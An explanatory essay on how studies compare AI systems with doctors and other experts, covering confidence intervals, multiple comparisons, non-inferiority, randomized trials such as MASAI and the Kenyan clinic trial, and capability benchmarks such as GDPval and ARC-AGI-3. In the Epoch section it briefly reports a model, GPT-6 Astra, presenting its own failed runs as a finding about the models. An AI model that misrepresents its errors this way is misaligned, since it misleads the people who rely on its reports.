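With two doctors, a hundred times as many cases barely helps. Recruiting 18 more doctors helps more, even with only 76 cases.

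A multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for variation between doctors and between cases. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each, and how much comes from particular doctors finding particular cases hard. In the fullest version, every doctor reads every case. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends choosing readers who are typical of those who would do the job in practice, and showing them the cases in random order. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends such studies for new medical technology, and asks for many readers because their abilities vary. An AI system with fixed answers adds no variation between readers, but a language model may answer the same case differently each time, so researchers should run it more than once.

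A study with only two doctors can't precisely estimate how much doctors vary. It can still show that the AI system did better than those two doctors on similar patients. The emergency results support that conclusion for the first two stages, but they don't support a claim about internal medicine specialists in general, let alone emergency doctors. On admission, doctor 1 was seven patients ahead of doctor 2 but only two behind o1, so the choice of doctor mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the diagnosis.

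The other experiments make it more plausible that o1's lead extends beyond two people. The experiment on managing patients used scores from 46 doctors working with ordinary references. But it had only five cases, and collecting more answers to the same cases can make a result look more certain than it is. In the preprint, o1-preview led these doctors by 49 points, with a confidence interval from 32 to 66. In the published version, it led by 48 points, with an interval from 38 to 59. The main change was that the researchers had collected three answers per case from the model. The extra answers made the estimate of its performance on those five cases more precise, but provided no information about how it would perform on others.

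Researchers make the same mistake on a larger scale when they count every answer as independent. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* tested AI software against 11 radiologists on X-rays of cats and dogs. According to a published commentary, the study collected over 16,000 findings from about 50 cases, then used a test that treats each finding as independent. For a score near 50%, 16,000 independent findings would give a margin of error below one percentage point, while 50 independent cases would give about 14 points. The true margin lies between the two, and the study probably overstated its statistical significance, according to the commentary.

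### Choosing the winner after the race

A P value of 0.05 has its usual meaning only if the researchers would have reported the same comparison whatever the result. Suppose they test ten versions of an AI system on 76 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 60%, the same as the doctors. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 69% on average, and a paper that reports only that version will show a nine-point lead that doesn't exist. Real versions tend to get the same cases right, so the effect is usually smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues list this practice among the causes of false claims. Testing the best version once more on new cases removes the problem.

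Measuring several outcomes has a similar effect. If an AI system and doctors are equally good on six unrelated outcomes, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 0.05 threshold. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides that threshold by the number of comparisons.

The emergency experiment compared o1 with two doctors at three stages. Correcting for these six comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, and even a result where the model did better on ten patients and the doctor on one would narrowly miss it. But the correction is conservative, and all six comparisons favoured the model. The six results aren't independent, because the same patients and doctors appeared at every stage, but luck is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It is much less likely to explain 78 perfect write-ups against 28.

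Brodeur and colleagues also published outcomes on which the model had no clear lead. For 18 of the 20 cases in the write-up experiment, they counted how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss appeared in each list at triage. The model's lists included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors' lists. They mention this among the study's limitations, although they write in the abstract that the model outperformed doctors "in all experiments". This outcome is arguably the most important one in an emergency department, but in the preprint they list it as secondary and the quality of the write-up as primary.

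Researchers can best show that they ranked their outcomes before seeing the results by registering a protocol, a public, dated document that names the version of the AI system, the threshold, the number of cases and doctors, the main outcome and the analysis. Neither version of the study mentions one in its main text. Researchers can still explore their data after registering, but readers will know which analyses they planned.

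Selection also happens between papers, and no correction within a paper can fix it. Suppose 200 teams each compare doctors with an AI system that is exactly as accurate as they are. About five teams will find that the AI system is significantly better, about five will find that the doctors are, and about 190 will find no significant difference. If only the first five publish, every study that readers see will favor AI. Registration helps here too, because the registry still lists studies that were never published.

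Researchers can publish an unfavourable result and still leave it out of later papers. In comments to Science Media Centre España (2026), Xing praised a new study of AMIE, Google's medical language model, for correcting properly for multiple comparisons. But he noted that doctors had written more practical and more cost-effective care plans than AMIE in the team's previous study, which involved real patients. The new study returned to simulated patients and did not address that finding.

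### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

A small study can fail to find a difference even when the true one is large. To claim that an AI system is as good as experts, researchers need to decide in advance on a margin, the largest gap that would not matter (5 percentage points, for example), and then show that the true gap is probably smaller.

| Claim | What the confidence interval for the AI system's lead must show |
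|---|---|
| Superiority: the AI system is better | The whole interval is above 0 |
| Non-inferiority: the AI system is not much worse | The whole interval is above −5 |
| Equivalence: the two are about the same | The whole interval is between −5 and +5 |

Non-inferiority is often the most useful of these claims. A hospital might reasonably adopt a program that is slightly less accurate than a specialist if it is available all night and costs much less. The margin should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Among 100 cancers, a margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity allows up to five more to be missed.

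On the six unpublished cases, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than doctors with ordinary references (confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9, P = 0.055). Brodeur and colleagues write that the model "performed comparably" to the doctors. With a margin of 5 points, the result would show non-inferiority. It narrowly fails to show superiority and falls far short of showing equivalence, since the model could be 40 points better. The model scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4, but the interval, −19.0 to 27.7, is too wide to support any of the three claims.

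Critics of the study made the same mistake in a letter to *Science*, which calls o1 and the doctors "equivalent" on admission, when the difference was no longer significant. At that stage, o1 was right about two more patients than doctor 1. If o1 alone was right about eight patients and doctor 1 alone about six, the confidence interval for o1's lead would run from about −7 to +12 percentage points, too wide to show equivalence with a margin of 5 points. On admission, o1 was also right about nine more patients than doctor 2, the same lead it had over doctor 1 at triage.

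The letter also argues that the model's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. This may be true, but a significant result at triage and a non-significant one on admission don't prove it. Proving it would require testing whether the lead changed by more than chance would explain. Between triage and admission, the model's lead over doctor 1 went from nine patients to eight and then two, while its lead over doctor 2 went from 13 to 15 and then nine.

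A non-significant result can also give false reassurance about leakage. o1-preview scored 79.8% on the puzzle cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on those published afterwards (P = 0.59). Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that this made contamination unlikely but didn't rule it out. The percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were new. The interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +23 points, so memorized answers could have raised the model's score on the older cases considerably. The model's 97% score on the six unpublished cases is better evidence against memorization, but six is a very small sample.

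Careless research makes superiority harder to show but can make non-inferiority easier. Suppose a doctor is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, an AI system is right in 85%, and the non-inferiority margin is 7 points. The AI system should fail, because it trails by 10 points. But if the reference standard is wrong at random in a fifth of cases, the doctor's measured score falls to 77% and the AI system's to 71%. That 6-point gap is within the margin, so with enough cases the AI system will pass.

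## Does higher accuracy lead to better care?

A hospital could install a program that is more accurate than its doctors without improving its patients' health. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the study in which o1 outscored two doctors on emergency patients, told Narang that the result did not mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

An accurate result helps a patient only if someone who can act on it receives it in time, believes it, and makes a better decision for the patient because of it. An AI system that flags 15 people whose illness their doctors would have missed may therefore help fewer than 15 of them.

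| What happens next | People who can still benefit |
|---|---|
| The system flags the illness | 15 |
| A doctor sees the alert in time | 12 |
| The doctor believes it | 9 |
| The doctor changes the treatment | 6 |
| The new treatment works better than the old one | 2 |

Among 100 people with the illness, a 15-point gain in sensitivity would detect 15 more cases and make two of those people healthier. People with false alarms go through the same steps after the test, and some receive treatment they don't need.

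A study of accuracy can't measure whether an AI system improves patients' health. Researchers compare answers with a reference standard, often using the records of patients whose treatment ended years ago, so the answers can't affect those patients. In a randomized trial, researchers can assign patients to care with or without the AI system and count how many in each group recover, fall ill or die. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the system and how people used its results.

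Sometimes the main benefit of AI is speed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinicians working with AI, describes a trial at four stroke centres. Software checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the treatment team through a group messaging app. Doctors began removing clots about 11 minutes sooner, but the trial was not designed to show whether patients recovered better.

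### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI breast screening trial followed women for longer than most medical AI trials follow patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

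| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists using AI therefore found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and Sánchez reports that their reading workload was 44% lower.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, so the result narrowly shows non-inferiority, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Non-inferiority is still useful because AI saved radiologists'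 time.

The rates imply that the AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra 74 would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Many may be slow-growing cancers that AI found earlier than the next mammogram would have. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Chance may also explain part of the mismatch.

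Overdiagnosis can raise sensitivity without helping anyone. If radiologists in the group without AI had found another 74 harmless cancers, their sensitivity would have risen from 74% to about 78%. There are some signs of a real benefit. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain these differences. According to Sánchez, none of the trial's three main reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

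Adenomas are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In a trial of 685 people, AI software that highlights adenomas during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain came mainly from growths under a centimetre across. Neither this trial nor a similar one with 1,058 patients measured whether fewer people later developed bowel cancer.

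### When doctors consult an AI system

In breast screening and colonoscopy, a doctor can check the software's suggestion by looking at the spot it marked. Sánchez suggests that advice about a diagnosis is harder to use because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. The doctors' scores on the six unpublished cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study came from a trial by Goh and colleagues. That trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, two points higher than the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

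AI advice can also improve doctors' judgement without making them more decisive. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. The researchers had arranged for the AI advice to be correct, and the 121 clinicians predicted the disease better with it than with a familiar scoring rule. But in negative cases they requested a confirmatory test 45% to 51% of the time with two versions of the AI advice, compared with 30% with the rule, and they trusted those two versions less.

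The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. In the trial, 82 doctors from seven hospitals in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three rare rheumatic diseases from published case reports. Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, shows that doctors in the control group could use any resource except language models.

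| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right first diagnosis before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right disease among three suggestions | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the scores before and after. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant, but the time saved was very unlikely to be due to chance.

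In the ALLIANCE trial, Prof. Valmed working alone also got 33.3% of the first diagnoses right, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). It was more accurate than doctors without help but no more accurate than doctors with ordinary references, so it had no accuracy advantage over those references to offer its users. This undercuts the way ALLIANCE is sometimes presented, as a case of an accurate system that failed to help its users. Users' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy. The trial included only three cases, so it provides little evidence about other diseases.

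The largest of these trials of language models, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. It tested a tool, built on GPT-4o, that checked clinicians' notes as they typed and showed a red alert when something looked wrong or dangerous. An earlier study of nearly the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

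In the trial, the researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with the tool more often recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

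The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Treatment failed so rarely that even a perfect tool could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

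The officers also often didn't follow the advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of the cases.

### When patients consult a chatbot

A patient who consults a chatbot has to decide what to tell it and which advice to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally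 use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

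The drop between the first two rows suggests that the models often didn't get the information they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. In two other conversations, people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

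The final drop shows that participants often failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The scoring probably exaggerates this, because it favours longer lists, and the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation while participants listed only 1.33. But participants also chose poorly, since 39% of the conditions in their answers were relevant, only slightly more than the 34% of those the chatbots mentioned.

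Compared with people who used a chatbot, people without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Most participants in every group chose the wrong course of action, and the error rate was about the same across groups.

The participants weren't ill, and the researchers collected the data in 2024, so the chatbots are now old. A newer model might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues write that newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but that it is unclear whether people would do better when using them. They also repeated the test with language models playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so other studies that use simulated patients call for caution.

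### Would the AI do better without the doctor?

If doctors fail to use good advice, one response is to remove the doctor. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that *JAMA* published in August. Ezekiel Emanuel is a physician and bioethicist. Two of his co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Vinod Khosla is an investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company.

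They write that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly, while doctors who rely on it may lose skills. They argue that a doctor who supervises AI will probably make care worse once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030.

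Emanuel explained to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that a doctor who can overrule an AI system will correct some of its mistakes but also reject some of its correct answers, and that the better the system is, the fewer mistakes there are to correct. For example, a doctor might catch half of the system's errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct answers.

| System's accuracy alone | Errors corrected, per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy with the doctor |
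|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 16 | 88.4% |
| 95% | 25 | 19 | 95.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 97.5% |

With these figures, the doctor improves results until the system's accuracy reaches about 96%, and above that she makes them worse. The argument is sound, but the threshold depends on how well she can tell the system's errors from its correct answers. If she wrongly overruled only one correct answer in 1,000, she would still improve a system that was right 99% of the time. She could do this even if she were much less accurate working alone, for example by noticing that the system had the wrong patient's records.

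Studies of how people use AI advice give Emanuel and colleagues considerable support. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where AI alone had beaten humans alone, the two together did worse than AI alone. Goh and colleagues' trial showed the same pattern. Doctors may also catch too few of AI's errors to supervise it properly. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

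People and AI together can diagnose more accurately than either alone. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students using a language model were more accurate than both students with ordinary resources and the model alone. They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students. They may have done well because they spent that time checking the model's answers, but the trial didn't test this.

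The evidence that AI beats physicians at the five basic tasks is weaker than Emanuel and colleagues suggest. For gathering information, they cite a study in which Google's AMIE and primary care doctors interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. Physicians who rated the interviews approved of how AMIE drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors. Everyone communicated by text, so the doctors couldn't see or hear the patient.

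The essay cites a diagnosis result in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right disease first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The figures of 20 physicians and 302 cases match those in McDuff and colleagues' experiment, where doctors did considerably better once they could look things up. The essay also cites Microsoft's 2025 study on choosing tests, in which doctors worked without references or colleagues.

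The best evidence that AI benefits patients comes from a randomized trial on managing diabetes. Patients who used a voice-based AI system to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of this difference may come from the system being available more often than a doctor, rather than from better judgement, but patients would benefit either way.

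John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that some of the cited studies are simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict the essay's conclusions. The Chinese site IT Home relayed his comments from *WIRED* in *JAMA paper says AI has surpassed human doctors* (2026). Whyte is right about the simulations, and Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol also called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven", according to Southwick.

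Whyte's example of contrary evidence was a study from February 2026, apparently the one by Bean and colleagues. Its results pose problems for both sides. The chatbots did far better alone than with people, as Emanuel and colleagues would expect. But the chatbots working alone received complete written scenarios, which no patient provides. Without a doctor, there would still be a patient who forgets symptoms, misunderstands questions and ignores advice. The study also didn't include doctors, so it can't show that patients need one.

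Whyte also told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians must stay involved, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' preferences matter, but they don't show which kind of care keeps more patients alive. Whyte questioned, in an Advisory Board briefing (2026), whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive tasks, so this objection bears more on whether AI could replace doctors than on whether it outperforms them at those tasks.

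Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow recommended steps in order to improve care, and have learned that better scores don't always make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but the rate of treatment failure didn't change significantly. But clinicians in that trial could ignore the tool and often did, so it can't show how patients would have fared if the AI had made the decisions.

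The policy of keeping a doctor in charge also needs evidence. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and the Kenyan trial made the same comparison for clinical officers. Neither tested AI working alone. A trial could settle the dispute by randomly assigning similar patients to AI alone, to doctors using AI, or to doctors without it, and then comparing the patients' health. Emanuel told Southwick that unresolved questions about regulation, liability and payment are holding back studies in real clinics.

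Such a trial would also have to be very large if it counted deaths and hospital admissions, because these are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes at clinics like theirs would require more than 100,000 patients. MASAI reached that size because Sweden already had a national screening programme.

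## Do claims about general AI capability have the same faults?

AI developers also claim that their systems match or beat experts at work that involves no patients, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or preparing a financial report. The tests behind these claims have much the same parts as a diagnostic study.

| Diagnostic study | Capability test |
|---|---|
| Patients | Questions or tasks |
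| Reference standard | An answer key, an automatic check or a panel of graders |
| The two index tests | The AI system and the people it competes with |
| Threshold | How readily each side guesses, and how much it writes |
| Case mix | The topics and difficulty of the questions |

Diagnostic accuracy methods don't fit claims about general AI capability perfectly. Researchers can enrol every patient who comes to a clinic in a given month, but test designers write reasoning problems themselves because nobody can collect every one that comes up. They have no natural case mix to check their choices against, and two designers can disagree about what a fair selection is without either having made a mistake.

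Open-ended work also has no counterpart to a healthy patient. A mammogram may show no cancer, but every request for a sales report calls for one. Sensitivity and specificity therefore have no direct equivalent, so researchers ask graders how good a report is, or which of two is better. Something like a false alarm can still happen, because a report may contain invented figures and a reviewer may criticise faults that a paper doesn't have. A test that rewards good points without penalising such errors will favour whoever writes more.

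### Who supplies the human score

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare with an AI system's score. In 2025 Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. Their checklist covers how researchers design a baseline, recruit people, run the test, analyse the scores and report the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has similar items. Developers who follow it report how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's.

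Studies in which people grade the answers have similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined language-technology conference papers in which people rated pieces of text. Of these papers, 15% didn't report how many samples people rated and 23% didn't report the number of raters. None had calculated in advance how many samples it needed.

Who belongs in a human baseline depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. That sample would suit a claim about "human-level" ability, but a claim that AI outperforms virologists needs a baseline of virologists.

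### Why virologists scored 21%

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment with a virus went wrong. In 2025 its makers reported that an OpenAI model had outscored most of the virologists who took the test. On the questions without images, experts scored 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model.

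This is a strikingly low score for experts on a test that virology experts wrote and reviewed. The scoring probably explains part of it, since each question asks people to select every correct statement from a list and gives no credit for a partly correct selection. Suppose a list has five statements and errors on them are independent. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right about 24% of the time, while an AI system that judges 85% correctly will do so about 44% of the time. The AI system's score is almost twice as high, although its lead on individual statements is only 10 points. The scoring has one advantage over Microsoft's puzzle cases, because nobody can raise their score by selecting everything.

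A low expert score could also mean that many virologists disagree with the answer key. If so, an AI system could gain marks by matching the question writers' opinions, as in the earlier example of a flawed reference standard. Expert review should have removed many bad questions, but a separate group of virologists would need to examine the questions that experts most often got wrong.

Beam's developers used only the 107 questions without images, leaving out the other 172, and they warn readers not to apply the results to the full test. Troubleshooting often involves looking at a cell culture or a gel, so the smaller test leaves out a skill that virologists use. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

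### Comparing finished work

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, compares AI systems and professionals on tasks such as preparing spreadsheets, legal documents and slides. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the experts who supplied them had an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI systems and people.

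The best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a result in which a competitor's model came first. Scores have since risen, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When ties count as successes for the AI system, it can score 50% while losing more comparisons than it wins. If it wins 35 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 50, it scores 50%, but the experts score 65% by the same rule. Counting ties this way can't explain the newer results. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so the experts could have matched it only if about 70% had been ties.

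Graders are a weaker reference standard than a biopsy. Two experts judging the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time. If they always had to pick a winner and made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 18% of the time. An AI system whose work was truly better in 20% of tasks would then appear to win about 31% of them. Random mistakes pull both sides' scores towards 50%, so they raise the weaker side's score, but they can't raise a score to 85%.

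A consistent preference for one style could bias the results. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. They also acknowledge that graders might have recognized some of the AI work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Replacing the experts with a language model makes grading cheaper but doesn't remove this problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeated the comparisons with a Gemini model as the judge. It found that three AI judges agreed on 72% to 77% of decisions, but that agreement could come from a shared bias toward the same style.

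The bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. GDPval gives the AI system a complete description of the work and all the files it needs, and accepts one finished product. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is. The test also leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or on unwritten knowledge.

The research group Epoch AI tested AI systems on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a finding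 about the models.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch's test is also biased, but against AI. The researchers removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. This lowers AI's average score, much as testing doctors on scans on which doctors had missed a diagnosis lowers theirs. Human employees' first drafts might also fall short of some requirements, so in a fair comparison graders would assess those too, without knowing who wrote each draft.

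The results of GDPval and Epoch's test can both be correct, because an AI system may produce a better document than an outside expert who receives the same instructions and still do worse than an employee who knows what her organisation wants.

What a benchmark measures depends on which tasks its designers consider important. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), another benchmark, argues that designers should choose the fields where advanced AI will be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity, instead of representing the whole economy. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate, which GDPval includes. The best model scores just 12%, so the tasks are hard for AI, but only a human baseline could show whether experts would do better.

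### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one.

Neither figure is the share of games the model won. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that runs the test, explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions the player took:

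level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions by the AI system)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and a system that fails the level scores zero. An AI system could therefore score about 70% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, or by failing some levels and doing well on the rest. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline.

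The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The designers kept only the games that met this threshold. Many games had six or more winners, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish them all. The baseline number of actions is roughly the median among only the people who completed the level.

These choices favour people, because the designers discarded games that people found too hard and ignored unsuccessful players when they set the baseline. That makes a win for AI more convincing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted setup and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

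GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the higher figure and said that the model "saturates" the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributed that figure to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the games, then tried them on others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A harness like this contains strategies that people worked out, so a model's score with it partly measures those people's intelligence.

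OpenAI's adapted setup seems to be different. According to ARC Prize, it preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. These features give the model memory, not advice about the games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A person who forgot everything except her notes after each move would also play worse, so the adapted setup is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played.

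The standard score is still better for comparing models from different companies, because all the models play under the same conditions. The adapted score is better evidence of what a model can do with its usual memory. ARC Prize published both, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

Even a fair win on these games doesn't show that a model outperforms humans at everything else. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch of GPT-6 Astra the start of an "AGI era". EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but that the company's announcement gave no GDPval score for the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agreed that the result was impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected the model to have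 many problems with open-ended tasks. His objection is about applicability and doesn't depend on any fault in the test.

### Reviewing scientific papers

Peer reviewers look for faults in a paper, so their work resembles diagnosis more than most professional tasks do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI systems. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best human reviewer of each paper.

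| | Best human reviewer | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Average significance of correct criticisms, from 0 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Enough evidence | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Correct, significant and well supported | 48.2% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 led by about 12 points on the combined measure (P = 0.009), although more of its criticisms were wrong. The lead depends heavily on the ratings of significance, which were the least reliable. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance 60% of the time and on its correctness 86% of the time.

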